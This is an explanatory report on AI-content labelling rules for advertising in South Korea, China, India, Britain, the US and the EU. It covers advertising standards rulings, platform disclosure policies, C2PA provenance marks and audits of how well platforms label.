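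By mid-November 2026, South Korea had apparently not passed a law requiring platforms to preserve AI labels. A bill on the subject reached the National Assembly only on 18 June, and Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Network Act including provisions on preservation of AI-generated labels* (2026) listed it as under deliberation. At a seminar on 16 November, Park Ji-yeon, who heads the technology and media group at Bae, Kim & Lee, said that no clear rule requires social media and streaming platforms to keep labels in place. Park's call for a separate law, reported in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백…”별도 법률로 규율해야* (홍, 2026), suggests that the legislature had not yet passed one.

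An amendment to the same telecommunications law took effect on 7 July 2026, but it is separate from the announced duty to label every AI-made advertisement. Shin & Kim's *불법·허위조작정보 유통 방지를 위한 정보통신망법 시행령 국무회의 통과* (2026) describes it as a measure against illegal and fabricated information. It introduced higher damages and fines for people who repeatedly post such material, and it requires large online services to adopt policies for handling it. The amendment could affect an advertiser that uses a deepfaked celebrity. ChemRadar's list of South Korean measures, which includes compulsory labels on AI-generated photos and videos and a ban on removing them, would therefore mislead readers who take it as a list of laws in force.

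### What the grace period suspends

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that provide generative AI, or products and services that use it, to tell users in advance that they are using AI. These businesses must also disclose that an output is AI-generated where people could find it hard to distinguish from reality. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US government's International Trade Administration, notes that the authorities expect clearer labelling on content that users can download or share than on content that stays inside a service.

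The act plainly covers a company that sells an image generator. On the ordinary reading, a cosmetics brand that uses the generator to make a poster is a user, because it does not offer anyone an AI service. The act therefore does not oblige the brand to label the poster. The act would cover the brand if it offered customers its own AI tool, such as a virtual mirror that shows them wearing a lipstick.

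The Ministry of Science and ICT, which implements the act, will generally not investigate or fine businesses during a grace period of at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. The duties already apply, but an advertising agency may still receive unlabelled files from a generator whose provider feels no pressure to comply yet.

The science ministry's grace period on fines does not bind the KFTC, which applies its endorsement guidelines under the Fair Labeling and Advertising Act, or the food and drug ministry, which enforces the ban on AI-made experts. A brand that relied on the grace period to postpone its labels until 2027 would be breaking a rule that has applied since June.

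The act's labelling duty may change before anyone has enforced it. Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the act (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would exempt simple editing help, such as colour correction or generating a background. Another would have AI developers add machine-readable marks to content and leave visible labels to the businesses that build services on their AI, which resembles the EU's division between providers and deployers. The science ministry scheduled a public hearing for December on its own reform plan, which focuses on whom the act should bind.

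### China: services, platforms and uploaders

China has the most complete labelling duties of the three countries. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels and hidden ones, which are metadata identifying the service that made the file. According to BKL, the hidden label is meant to let the authorities trace content after others have redistributed or changed it. Metadata is easily lost, though, and screenshots usually don't preserve it.

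The company that runs the AI service must add the hidden label, and also a visible one where its service produces things such as realistic faces, cloned voices or lifelike scenes. If a customer asks for a file without the visible label, the company may supply it, provided that its user agreement makes clear that the customer is then responsible for labelling and that it keeps a log of the request for at least six months. An agency can therefore get a poster image without a visible label, but it becomes responsible for labelling the image.

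Platforms that distribute content must check its metadata for a hidden label and, if they find one, tell the audience that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that the content is synthetic, the notice must say that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Uploaders must declare synthetic content and use the platform's labelling tool, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label. These duties apply to advertisers as they do to other uploaders, whether or not an advertisement deceives anyone.

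China has a separate rule for live selling because digital hosts, computer-generated presenters that can sell all night, have become common there. Rules on live-streaming commerce that took effect on 1 February 2026 require sellers who use an AI-generated figure to label it and to keep reminding viewers that it is AI-generated, since people who join late would miss a single notice at the start.

China's Advertising Law is harder to apply to digital hosts. It forbids endorsers to recommend products they have not used and bars them from advertisements for medicines and health food. But it defines an endorser as a person or organisation, and a wholly invented host is neither, so a seller might claim that these limits do not apply. That claim would be of little help if the host described results that nobody had obtained, because the law treats invented effects of using a product as false advertising,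 whoever or whatever describes them.

### India: a duty on platforms

India amended its Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026, effective 20 February. The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", meaning computer-made or altered audio or visual content that seems real and shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take for genuine. The definition excludes good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment or noise reduction, if it does not materially change the meaning. It also excludes work done only to improve accessibility or translation.

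India's definition is narrower than the EU's, which expressly includes objects. Both cover a generated image of a woman drinking tea. A generated packet of tea on a white background could be a deepfake in the EU if it makes the product look better than it is. The Indian rules probably do not cover it, because it shows no person and, on most readings, no event.

In India, the duties fall on intermediaries, which are online services that carry or help to create other people's content. A service that offers tools for making synthetic content must label what users make and, as far as technically feasible, embed lasting metadata. Social media services with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, take technical steps to check the answer and label the content if it is synthetic. A service that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content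 through risks losing its legal immunity for what its users post. The government proposed a minimum label size in its October 2025 draft but dropped it from the final rules.

An advertiser therefore encounters the Indian rules as a question on an upload form. The rules cover online intermediaries, so an advertiser showing the same film on television or in a cinema does not have to answer that question. New York's law would require a notice in both places.

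The Advertising Standards Council of India, the advertising industry's own body, covers part of that gap. Its 2021 influencer guidelines require a virtual influencer to disclose prominently that consumers are not dealing with a real human being. The rule applies to a computer-generated character with followers, but less obviously to an anonymous generated model in a single advertisement. Consumer law goes further on testimonials. India's 2022 guidelines on misleading advertisements require an endorsement to reflect the endorser's genuine opinion and to rest on adequate information about the product or experience with it. A generated customer has no opinion, so labelling the upload would not meet the first requirement.

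## Advertising standards bodies and industry codes

The Advertising Standards Council of India is one of many self-regulatory bodies in advertising. Typically the industry writes a code, a separate organisation rules on complaints, and media companies refuse space to advertisers who ignore the rulings. India's disclosure rule for virtual influencers is unusual, because most such codes have no general duty to disclose AI. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority has banned several advertisements made with AI, including one that carried an AI label, because they misled, offended or appealed to children.

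### How the British system works

The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), made up of trade associations of advertisers, agencies and media companies, writes the British code for non-broadcast advertising. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), founded in 1962, applies it. According to CAP's *How the System Works*, a separate finance board pays for the system, mainly through a levy on advertising spending, and most members of the council that decides cases have no connection with the marketing business. Anyone can complain, and the ASA can also open a case itself. The advertiser then has to prove its claims.

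The ASA cannot fine anyone. It tells the advertiser to change or withdraw the ad, publishes the ruling, and relies mainly on the bad publicity. If an advertiser will not comply, the ASA can name it on a web page designed to come up when people search for the company, and buy search ads that point out the breach. CAP can advise media owners to refuse the advertiser space, and Royal Mail can withdraw its discount on bulk post. These measures hurt an established brand far more than a web shop that can reopen under another name.

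The ASA can refer a persistently misleading advertiser to Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law and can ask a court for an injunction. Broadcasters' licences from Ofcom, the communications regulator, require them to follow ASA rulings, and Ofcom can fine those that don't, so a ruling against a television commercial is binding in practice.

An advertiser who is unsure about a synthetic image can ask the Copy Advice team at the UK's Committee of Advertising Practice before publishing. The advice is free and confidential, but the Advertising Standards Authority can still rule against an ad that the team approved.

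### Two questions instead of a duty

The ASA published its position in 2025, before it had any rulings on disclosure. Its *Disclosure of AI in Advertising* recommends that advertisers ask whether the audience is likely to be misled if they don't disclose AI use. If so, it recommends asking whether a disclosure would clarify the ad's message or contradict it.

Many uses of AI need no disclosure because they are unlikely to mislead the audience. Advertisers have long removed clutter from backgrounds, improved the weather and hired animators without telling anyone, and the ASA sees little difference for consumers when software does the same work faster. It also counts swapping a facial expression as a minor change. That is right for a model in a coat advert, but not for a woman who has just tasted a yoghurt, because her smile is part of the claim about the product.

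Because a disclosure must not contradict the ad, an AI label cannot remedy a false claim. In the ASA's example, an advertiser uses an AI-generated image that exaggerates a cosmetic's effect and relies on an AI disclosure to correct the impression. The ad is still likely to break the code, because the disclosure contradicts the image. A label can help when it adds a fact consistent with the rest of the ad, for instance that an influencer is AI-generated or that a deepfake is included only as a joke.

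### The robot puppy

The ruling on WiggyDog, a toy seller run by UAB CommerceCore, shows how the ASA reasons about synthetic footage. Over footage of puppies, a woman who described herself as a grandmother said that the toy "barks when you talk to him" and recognised her granddaughter's voice. She also said three neighbours had asked where the family had adopted it.

The ASA decided that consumers would understand from both the voice-over and the footage that the toy looked and behaved like a real dog. The company provided no evidence that it did. It replied only that it had reviewed the ad internally, stopped running it and would not use it again. Although the company had already withdrawn the ad, the ASA published a ruling that it was misleading, unsubstantiated and exaggerated, and told the company not to suggest in words or pictures that its product looked or behaved like a real dog.

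The ASA's ruling on the robotic dog ad did not discuss labels. *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading*, by the law firm Wiggin, dates the ruling to 25 March 2026 and concludes that a disclaimer would not have made the ad acceptable. Applying the ASA's own questions gives the same answer. The ad misled viewers, and a notice reading "AI-generated footage" would have contradicted the voice-over, which described the toy as moving "exactly like a real puppy", while some viewers would still have believed the grandmother.

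The 22 complainants objected to how the ad presented the toy, so the ASA did not consider whether the grandmother existed. Its ruling also could not remove similar ads from the market. STV News reported that ITV had found AI-made images and videos promoting the product as "Wuffy", "Wiggy" and "Waggy".

### Invented cobblers and ageless gamblers

In a 2025 ruling, the ASA itself challenged ads for Henry's Boots. They showed a cobbler closing his workshop after more than 30 years, along with a made-up newspaper page about his farewell and discounts of up to 80%. The ASA understood that the pictures were AI-generated and that Henry did not exist. The seller never replied, and the ruling is addressed to "Person(s) unknown".

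The ASA upheld the case because nobody had shown that Henry made the boots by hand or that the business was closing. It did not rule that inventing a cobbler is a breach in itself. A company that really sells handmade boots could probably use a generated cobbler as a mascot, if it made clear that he was fictional. That disclosure would not have saved the ad for Henry's boots, because its false claims were about the boots and the sale.

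A label also does not make an ad compliant when the code restricts it for reasons other than deception. In May 2025 the betting company Midnite posted an AI video on X in which the footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold appeared to give a farewell speech to his Liverpool team-mates. Text on the video called it an "ai-generated parody". The ASA banned it because gambling ads may not feature people who appeal strongly to under-18s, and viewers would clearly recognise Alexander-Arnold. Knowing that the speech is fake may not reduce his appeal to children.

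Midnite lost another case in September 2026, over a TikTok ad built around an AI character who looked under 25. British gambling ads may not give a significant role to anyone who is, or seems to be, under 25. Tupikova (2026) reports in *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character* that the marketing affiliate that made the ad argued the man was not real and so had no age. The ASA looked instead at his "casual and youthful presentation". This is the sensible reading, because the rule is about how a figure appears to young viewers.

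Several other AI cases concern the treatment of women. In December 2023 the ASA upheld a complaint about AI Mirror, a photo-editing app, whose ad in a mobile game showed a real woman in tiny shorts with a cartoon face and the words "Try this Ai effect". The app's owner said that an agency had uploaded the ad and an algorithm had placed it in the game. The ASA still found the ad irresponsible and offensive.

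In January 2026 a YouTube ad for the video app PixVideo showed a woman before and after a cursor scribbled over her clothes, which disappeared to reveal bare skin. The company told the ASA that its app blocked explicit images. The ASA ruled against the ad for implying that users could digitally undress a woman and for condoning doing so without her consent. Eight people had complained, and none of their objections concerned whether they knew the picture was altered.

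Advertisers also remain responsible when a platform's software makes the ad. ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* cites a case in which the ASA held the clothing brand Stripe & Stare primarily responsible for an ad produced by Google's automated tools.

### The British industry's guide

The Advertising Association's 2026 guide gives British companies more detail than the ASA does, but it creates no new rules. It builds on principles published in 2023 by two trade bodies, one for advertisers and one for agencies. One of those principles is that the use of AI should be transparent where it features prominently in an ad and consumers are unlikely to notice it.

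The Advertising Association's guide ties disclosure to the risk of harm or misunderstanding. Obviously fictional or impossible scenes normally need no AI label. Advertisers should think harder about disclosure if an ad targets vulnerable people or could confuse a reasonable consumer about facts, product capabilities, endorsements or whether an event really happened.

The guide also sorts AI uses into three risk levels. Claims about health, safety or how well a product works, and AI content in regulated sectors such as gambling, are high risk and need a senior executive's approval. Using a real person's likeness with permission and disclosure is limited risk, and a manager can approve it. General creative work without likenesses needs only automated screening and occasional audits.

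The risk levels fit badly with the guide's advice on disclosure. An ad with a generated spokeswoman for a sofa company uses nobody's likeness, so it could count as minimal risk and receive only automated screening. Yet the guide advises considering disclosure when viewers could take an AI spokesperson for a real person. A company that adopts the risk levels should send every realistic generated person to a human reviewer, who can consider whether the ad needs a label.

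Although the guide is voluntary, the law firm RPC predicts in *The Advertising Association’s 2026 GenAI guide* (2026) that brands and agencies will write it into supplier contracts, and that the ASA may refer to it when judging whether an ad misleads.

### The American framework

The IAB, the American trade body for digital advertising, published a disclosure framework in January 2026 and replaced it with a second version on 18 August. The framework is voluntary, and the IAB has no power to enforce it. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, disclosure under the second version depends on whether the use of AI creates a material risk of misleading consumers about what they see, hear or interact with, not on how much AI was used in production.

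An advertiser uses three criteria to decide whether to disclose AI use. "Deception potential" is whether a sensible viewer could be wrong about what the content is, where it came from or whether it is genuine. "Material impact" is whether AI affects how the ad represents the product, its performance or other people's approval of it, in ways that influence purchases. "Expectation alignment" is whether the content goes beyond what consumers expect of ordinary advertising production.

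The IAB requires a label when a furniture shop generates a picture of a sofa in a living room without photographing either. The potential for deception is high because shoppers would take the picture for a photograph. They would also use it to judge the sofa, and most expect a catalogue picture to show a sofa that exists. The IAB does not require a label when a supplement company puts a real photograph of its product in front of a generated gym. Shoppers may think the gym is real, but they learn nothing false about the supplement, and advertisers have long used sets.

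The IAB defines "material" more broadly than American deception law does. Its definition covers any use of AI that could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or human-made, so an AI-generated model can be material even if she does not affect sales.

The IAB leaves a long list of uses unlabelled:

- In pictures and video, it exempts colour correction, the removal of dust and blemishes, upscaling and obviously stylised images. A car company may also use AI to remove the safety rigging from a stunt.
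- In sound, it exempts generated background music, anonymous synthetic voice-overs and authorised voice clones that read a commercial script.
- Generated people in a crowd need no label if their authenticity is immaterial to the message, and neither does an animated mascot.
- Headlines, product descriptions and most other text are exempt, though false claims in them remain unlawful.

A photorealistic AI influencer in a paid ad needs a label, as does a dead person's digital twin in any role. A living person's twin or voice needs one when it appears in invented events that viewers could take for real. In a borderline example from the framework, a racing champion's authorised voice clone narrates a re-creation of a race he really won, as though he had recorded it at the track that day. This needs a label because it presents the re-creation as a recording.

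The exemption for authorised clones is the weakest part of the IAB's guidance. The IAB reasons that people already know celebrity endorsements are paid, but viewers who know that Coca-Cola paid José Mourinho cannot tell from that whether he spoke the lines. The EU makes no exception for such clones, and the IAB tells advertisers there to follow the stricter law.

In the United States, New York requires advertisers to make similar corrections for the generated crowd, and California requires them to do so for the anonymous voice-over from January 2027.

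MediaPost's *IAB's AI Disclosure Rules Seek To Calm Regulators, Consumers* said cynics might see the January version of the framework as an attempt to head off regulators "before they arrive with sharper tools". Such a motive does not make the test bad, but it is a reason to read the exemptions closely.

### Rulings by the industry's other bodies

The American body closest to the ASA is the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. It hears challenges from competitors and opens cases from its own monitoring. If an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow a decision, the NAD can refer the matter to the FTC.

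Much of the NAD's recent AI work concerns what companies claim about AI in their products. National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026) describes claims about AI performance and features as an enforcement priority. The NAD's decisions on ordinary photographs are a better guide for synthetic images. *No Substitute for Substance* (Wolin and Desai, 2026) describes a case against the skincare company Pretty Boy, which had used before-and-after images and a perfect "health score" from a third party. The NAD found the company's evidence insufficient. An advertiser who generates the "after" face would need at least as much evidence as one who photographs it.

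A system that depends heavily on competitors' challenges suits claims about products, because a rival that loses sales to exaggerated claims about a face cream has a reason to pay for a case. The rival has little reason to object that the woman using the cream is computer-generated, especially if it also uses computer-generated models.

Most EU countries have self-regulatory bodies broadly similar to the ASA. They cooperate through the European Advertising Standards Alliance in Brussels, which passes complaints about foreign ads to the body in the country of origin. Article 50 of the AI Act now applies alongside these bodies' rules, so the national authority could fine an advertiser for an unlabelled deepfake even if the self-regulatory body decided that it had not misled any relevant consumers.

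The International Chamber of Commerce's advertising code is a model for many national ones. According to a summary on Mondaq, the ICC also advises that using generative AI does not by itself require disclosure, though particular circumstances may.

### When origin matters, or whenever AI appears

Industry codes mostly use a materiality trigger, under which disclosure depends on whether it matters to the audience that an ad is synthetic. Labelling laws mostly use a presence trigger, under which the advertiser must disclose whenever an ad contains a defined element, such as a synthetic performer.

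Actual rules mix the two. The EU's definition of a deepfake includes a test of whether people would mistake the content for real. The IAB describes its test as one of materiality, but its rule for images is that a realistic picture generated from a prompt needs a label however much a person edits it afterwards. Its rule on dead people's digital twins is a pure presence trigger. The same ad can therefore get different answers:

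| The ad contains | IAB framework | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generated model silently holding a bottle | Label | Label | Usually a label |
| Generated passers-by behind a real actor | No label | Label, read literally | Unclear |
| A celebrity's authorised voice clone reading a script | No label | No label | Label |
| A sofa and room generated from a prompt | Label | No label | Label if it could mislead about the sofa |
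| A real product on a generated background | No label | No label | No label unless it misleads about the product |

The best argument for a materiality rule is that it addresses the false belief, whatever technique produced it. The ASA handled a fake cobbler and a robot puppy without writing any rule about AI, and it would have ruled the same way if the puppy ad had used footage of live puppies. A presence rule has to define a technology that keeps changing. It also puts the same notice on a harmless passer-by and an invented patient, so viewers learn little from it about which one to worry about.

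The best argument against a materiality rule is that it lets the advertiser judge whether the audience would care, when the advertiser has a financial interest in the answer. The IAB cites a New York University finding that telling people an ad was made with generative AI cut its click-through rate by 31.5%. It uses the figure to argue against labelling everything, but a drop that large also suggests that many viewers do care. Even honest advertisers seem to be poor judges of this. In a survey by the IAB and the research firm Sonata Insights, 82% of advertisers believed consumers felt positive about AI-generated ads, while only 45% of the younger consumers surveyed did. It is much easier to determine whether a video contains a generated presenter, and an agency making thousands of versions can do so once for each template.

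Complaints can correct an advertiser's mistake about a product, because buyers eventually see what they bought. They work badly when an ad hides that a person in it is synthetic, because viewers who think the person is real have no reason to complain. The more realistic the person looks, the fewer complaints the regulator will get. For realistic synthetic people who present or demonstrate a product, a rule that requires disclosure whenever they appear is therefore better, and California's "prominently" test is a reasonable way to exempt background crowds. For sofas, backgrounds and retouching, the ASA's questions work better, because buyers need an accurate picture.

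## What advertising platforms require and how they label

Most online advertisements run through a handful of companies, and each has its own rules on synthetic media. TikTok requires a disclosure on any ad in which AI made or significantly changed the images, video or sound. Google expects commercial advertisers to disclose AI where local law requires it. Meta asks only political advertisers to disclose AI, and checks other ads for it itself.

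### TikTok

TikTok's *Misleading and false content*, part of its advertising policy, allows AI-generated and significantly edited media only in ads that disclose it. The advertiser can use TikTok's own label or add a caption, watermark or sticker. Significant edits include making the main subject dance or speak when they never did, but not adjusting the light, reducing noise, or removing or modifying a background. If TikTok finds undisclosed AI content, it rejects or restricts the ad.

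The silent model with the bottle therefore needs a label on TikTok even where no law requires one. The exemption for backgrounds is more lenient because it applies whatever the background shows. Under this policy, a hotel could put a generated beach behind a real pool without an AI label, although the ad would probably need one in the EU and would mislead guests anywhere.

Advertisers apply TikTok's own label by turning on a switch marked "This ad contains AI-generated content", which adds a notice at the bottom of the ad. TikTok warns that duplicating a campaign resets the switch. An agency that copies a labelled French campaign for nine other EU countries has to turn the switch on again for each copy, or a deepfake may run unlabelled.

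The switch is not available for Spark ads, which promote a post that is already on TikTok. For ordinary posts, TikTok has a separate label that the person posting adds. TikTok requires that label for cloned voices and swapped faces but not for generic text-to-speech narration (Rodrigue, 2026, *TikTok AI disclosure policy*). A brand that pays to promote an influencer's post should therefore check the label on that post.

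TikTok's rules may have become stricter. Stellar Search's *TikTok's AI ad disclosure rules are live* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post, reports a change on 21 July 2026, with penalties that rise from a warning to a 30-day suspension to a permanent ban. It also tells advertisers to label generated backgrounds. TikTok's policy page, last updated in September 2025, contains neither the penalties nor the rule on backgrounds. It advises advertisers to label when in doubt, so labelling a realistic generated background is the cautious choice.

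### Google and YouTube

Google requires election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that matters to an ad's claims. For commercial ads, Google's *AI Transparency in ads* explains that requirements differ by region and that advertisers must disclose in places such as the EU, India and New York. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Now Requires Disclosure Labels On AI-Generated Content* overstates this by describing a general requirement for outside AI tools.

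Google's three examples omit California, whose law takes effect in January, and South Korea, so advertisers can't rely on them as a complete guide to the law.

An advertiser can put the AI label in the image or video itself, or use a setting that Google began to introduce in five of its advertising products in July 2026. Google's policies restrict text overlays and watermarks on ads, but its *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* makes an exception for AI labels. Google also automatically labels some ads made with its own generative tools.

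Where Google's label appears depends on the viewer's location. According to Sharma (2026) in *Expanding AI transparency in ads*, people worldwide can open a panel called "How this ad was made" from the menu on ads in Search, YouTube and Discover. The law firm blog Advertising Law Updates reported in *Google Adds AI Transparency Features for Ad Placements* that declared ads also carry a visible overlay in places such as the EU, India and New York. Elsewhere, viewers have to open the menu to see the disclosure.

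In two of Google's products, the setting is also a data field that agencies' software can fill in, with the values "is synthetic" and "not synthetic". *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an agency cannot return the field to blank once it has chosen a value. This leaves a lasting record that an enforcer could later ask to see, including any false declaration that a generated presenter is "not synthetic". If the presenter came from Google's own tools, the file's marking may contradict the declaration, because Google marks those files whatever the advertiser declares.

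Google's July update mentions no penalty for a commercial advertiser who fails to declare synthetic media. It says that using the setting "doesn't guarantee compliance" with any regulation, so the main risk of a missing label comes from the law rather than from Google.

Since February 2024, Google Merchant Center has required sellers to keep a machine-readable tag on AI-generated product images. This applies even to an accurate picture of a mug, which probably needs no visible label in the EU. Google provides no labelling tool for publishers who sell their own advertising space through its software (*AI labeling regulations*, 2026), so if a newspaper sells a banner directly to a brand, the notice has to be in the banner.

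YouTube also labels ordinary videos, which matters to brands with their own channels. Uploaders must declare realistic synthetic content, and in 2026 YouTube began labelling AI-generated videos automatically even if the uploader had not declared them, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026).

### Meta and LinkedIn

Meta does not ask advertisers on Facebook and Instagram to declare AI use, except in ads about social issues, elections and politics. It adds an "AI info" label if they used Meta's generative tools to create or significantly edit an image. According to Meta, generating a background can count as a significant edit, but resizing an image or correcting its colour does not.

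In June 2026 Meta began to extend these labels to ads made with other companies' tools. It announced the change in an update to Pavón (2025), *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products*. Under the same update, the label usually appears on the "About this ad" screen, behind the three-dot menu.

In 2025 Meta promised that if its tools put a photorealistic generated person into an ad, "AI info" would appear next to the word "Sponsored", where viewers see it without opening anything. Meta now says the label will appear there only "sometimes". It says labeling may vary in regions with legal requirements, but advertisers cannot assume that Meta will display a notice on the ad itself.

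Meta's disclosure rules are stricter for ordinary posts than for ads. Meta requires users to label realistic synthetic video and audio in ordinary posts, and warns of penalties if they don't. On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI posts that users had not labelled (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). An influencer who posts a clip with a generated narrator therefore has to label it, while a brand that runs the same clip as an ad has nothing to declare to Meta. This lighter rule is hard to justify, since the ad is paid for and may reach more people.

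LinkedIn puts a "CR" badge on images that carry verified Content Credentials, a form of signed metadata. Selecting the badge shows whether the maker used generative AI, which software or camera produced the image, and who issued the credentials, according to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*. This is more informative than the "AI info" label, but only for people who select the badge. Because the badge can also appear on camera photographs, it does not by itself show that an image is synthetic.

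### How a platform learns that a file is synthetic

Platforms rely on what advertisers declare, on marks in the file and on detection software. TikTok uses all of them.

An advertiser's declaration is the easiest source of information for a platform to collect, and it can include details that no file contains, such as whether a voice is a clone. But it is reliable only if the advertiser is honest and well informed, and the brand employee who uploads a film may not know how the agency made it.

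The most developed kind of mark follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Software that follows the standard attaches a cryptographically signed record, known publicly as "Content Credentials", of how the file was made and edited. The signature also covers a digital fingerprint of the content, so other software can check whether anyone has since changed the content or the record. The absence of Content Credentials proves nothing about a file, since anyone can remove them.

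A simpler mark is Digital Source Type, an unsigned line of metadata defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. A watermark such as Google's SynthID is in the pixels or the sound itself, so it is more likely than metadata to survive when someone converts the file, but only software built to look for that watermark can find it.

Marks show that someone used AI, but a short label can easily misrepresent how much. In May 2024 Meta introduced a label reading "Made with AI". Photographers complained when it appeared on real photographs they had retouched with AI tools, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info" on 1 July.

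Detection models are programs trained on real and synthetic examples to estimate whether a new file is synthetic. They need no cooperation from the advertiser, but even a small error rate produces many mistakes on a large platform. Suppose 100,000 of a million ads are synthetic, and a model catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the real ones. It will label 90,000 synthetic ads correctly and 18,000 real ads wrongly, so one label in six will be false. Instagram acknowledges that its systems may get this wrong and lets creators ask for a review.

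### What happens to one file

If an agency makes a clip with a Google video generator, the file will contain Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark. A clip made with Meta AI would probably contain only IPTC metadata. Neither the audience nor the client would notice the difference.

An editor then cuts the clip, adds a logo and music, and exports the result as a new file. Editing software works on the frames and sound, which don't contain the credentials. If the software supports C2PA and the editor has turned the option on, it can write a new record that lists the generated clip as an ingredient. Otherwise the credentials are lost in the export, often without anyone intending it. The watermark may survive, though cropping, filters and heavy compression can weaken it.

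If the credentials survive the export, the platform still has to read them. When IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* compared platforms in 2026, Instagram appeared to read the IPTC line but not C2PA, while LinkedIn read C2PA but not the IPTC line. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the version of C2PA that Google used. On that evidence, LinkedIn would have recognised the agency's clip, but Instagram and Pinterest would not. The comparison covered ordinary posts, however, and Social Media Today later quoted Meta as saying it uses C2PA to identify AI content in ads.

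The platform then compresses the video into its own format, which usually destroys the metadata. It can read the credentials first and add a label, but anyone who downloads the clip gets a file without them. *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, a guide by the influencer marketing company Make Influence, cites a June 2026 analysis in which the think tank RAND doubted that the system could work when most platforms recompress every upload. If a retailer downloads the brand's clip and uses it in its own ad, the platform may be able to rely only on the watermark, its detection model and what the retailer tells it.

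The file may no longer contain a record of which elements are synthetic, so an agency has another reason to tell its client in writing.

### Audits of the platforms

In its first audit of AI labelling, in October 2025, the publication Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool.

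Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%, and was the only platform not to improve. The results depended partly on the device used to upload the file.

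The platforms could have done better with the technology they had. In the 2025 audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube recognised every file from OpenAI's tools, so they had working systems for reading at least one company's marks. David Evan Harris, who helped write the California AI Transparency Act, told Indicator the results show that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". His criticism is harsh on LinkedIn, but it is fair to Instagram, which often missed files from Meta's own tools.

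The Washington Post ran a smaller test in 2025 with a video that carried Content Credentials. None of the platforms tested kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube showed any notice. It put the notice in the video's description, which viewers have to open, and labelled the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI-related harms, reproduces the Post's findings.

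Other researchers have counted labels on content that was already online. In 2025 AI Forensics, which investigates platforms, examined search results and found labels on about half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery and on three of only 13 such posts on Instagram (23%).

Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) found a visible label on only 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation items. This is probably a better guide to deceptive advertising than Indicator's rates, because Indicator used tools whose makers had promised to mark their output. An advertiser using a fake doctor to sell pills can choose a tool that adds no marks.

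All of these researchers studied only unpaid posts, so their rates don't show how often platforms label marked files in ads. A platform may treat ads and unpaid posts differently, as Meta does in its rules.

Resemble AI's scan of Facebook and Instagram covered paid ads, but it checked only the ad text for disclosures, so it doesn't measure how often Meta applied its own label. Of the files Resemble flagged, 70% looked like real photographs or footage, and 46% showed a person. Rijo reported that Resemble also checked 971 files for provenance metadata and found none. Resemble collected the files from Meta's public archive after Meta had processed them, so advertisers or Meta may have removed the metadata, or the files may never have had any.

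### Why the advertiser stays responsible

New York and California exempt platforms that only carry an ad. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 also generally prevents anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of content that somebody else supplied, including a paid ad. A state that fined Facebook for an advertiser's missing label would probably face a challenge under that section. Putting the duty on the advertiser is also more practical, because the advertiser can find out how the ad was made, while the platform often has to guess.

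This reasoning is weaker when the platform makes the ad. Glossy's *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* describes how Meta has generated AI versions of fashion brands' ads, sometimes without the brand's approval. Neither Section 230 nor the state exemptions clearly cover a fashion model generated by Meta's own software. The brand could argue that it lacked the actual knowledge that New York requires, but only until its staff had seen the ads. Since the ASA holds brands responsible for such ads too, they should turn off automatic generation or review its output.

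The EU asks more of the largest platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether it creates systemic risks, for example to public health, elections or consumer protection. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. One measure listed in Article 35(1)(k) is to make deepfakes distinguishable through "prominent markings" and give users an easy way to flag them. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn, Pinterest and Amazon's shop all meet the user threshold.

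The article does not require platforms to label every deepfake. It introduces its list of measures with "may include", so a platform could choose others that deal with the risk. The act also forbids governments from making platforms monitor everything users post. The European Commission can question whether a platform's measures are adequate and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if they are not. A label that people find only by opening a menu would be hard to call a prominent marking, so Meta would need a more visible label in Europe.

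The same act requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive of their ads until a year after each one last ran. This makes European ads easier to audit than American ones, since in the United States Meta removes commercial ads from its archive when they stop running. However, the archive does not have to record whether an ad is synthetic.

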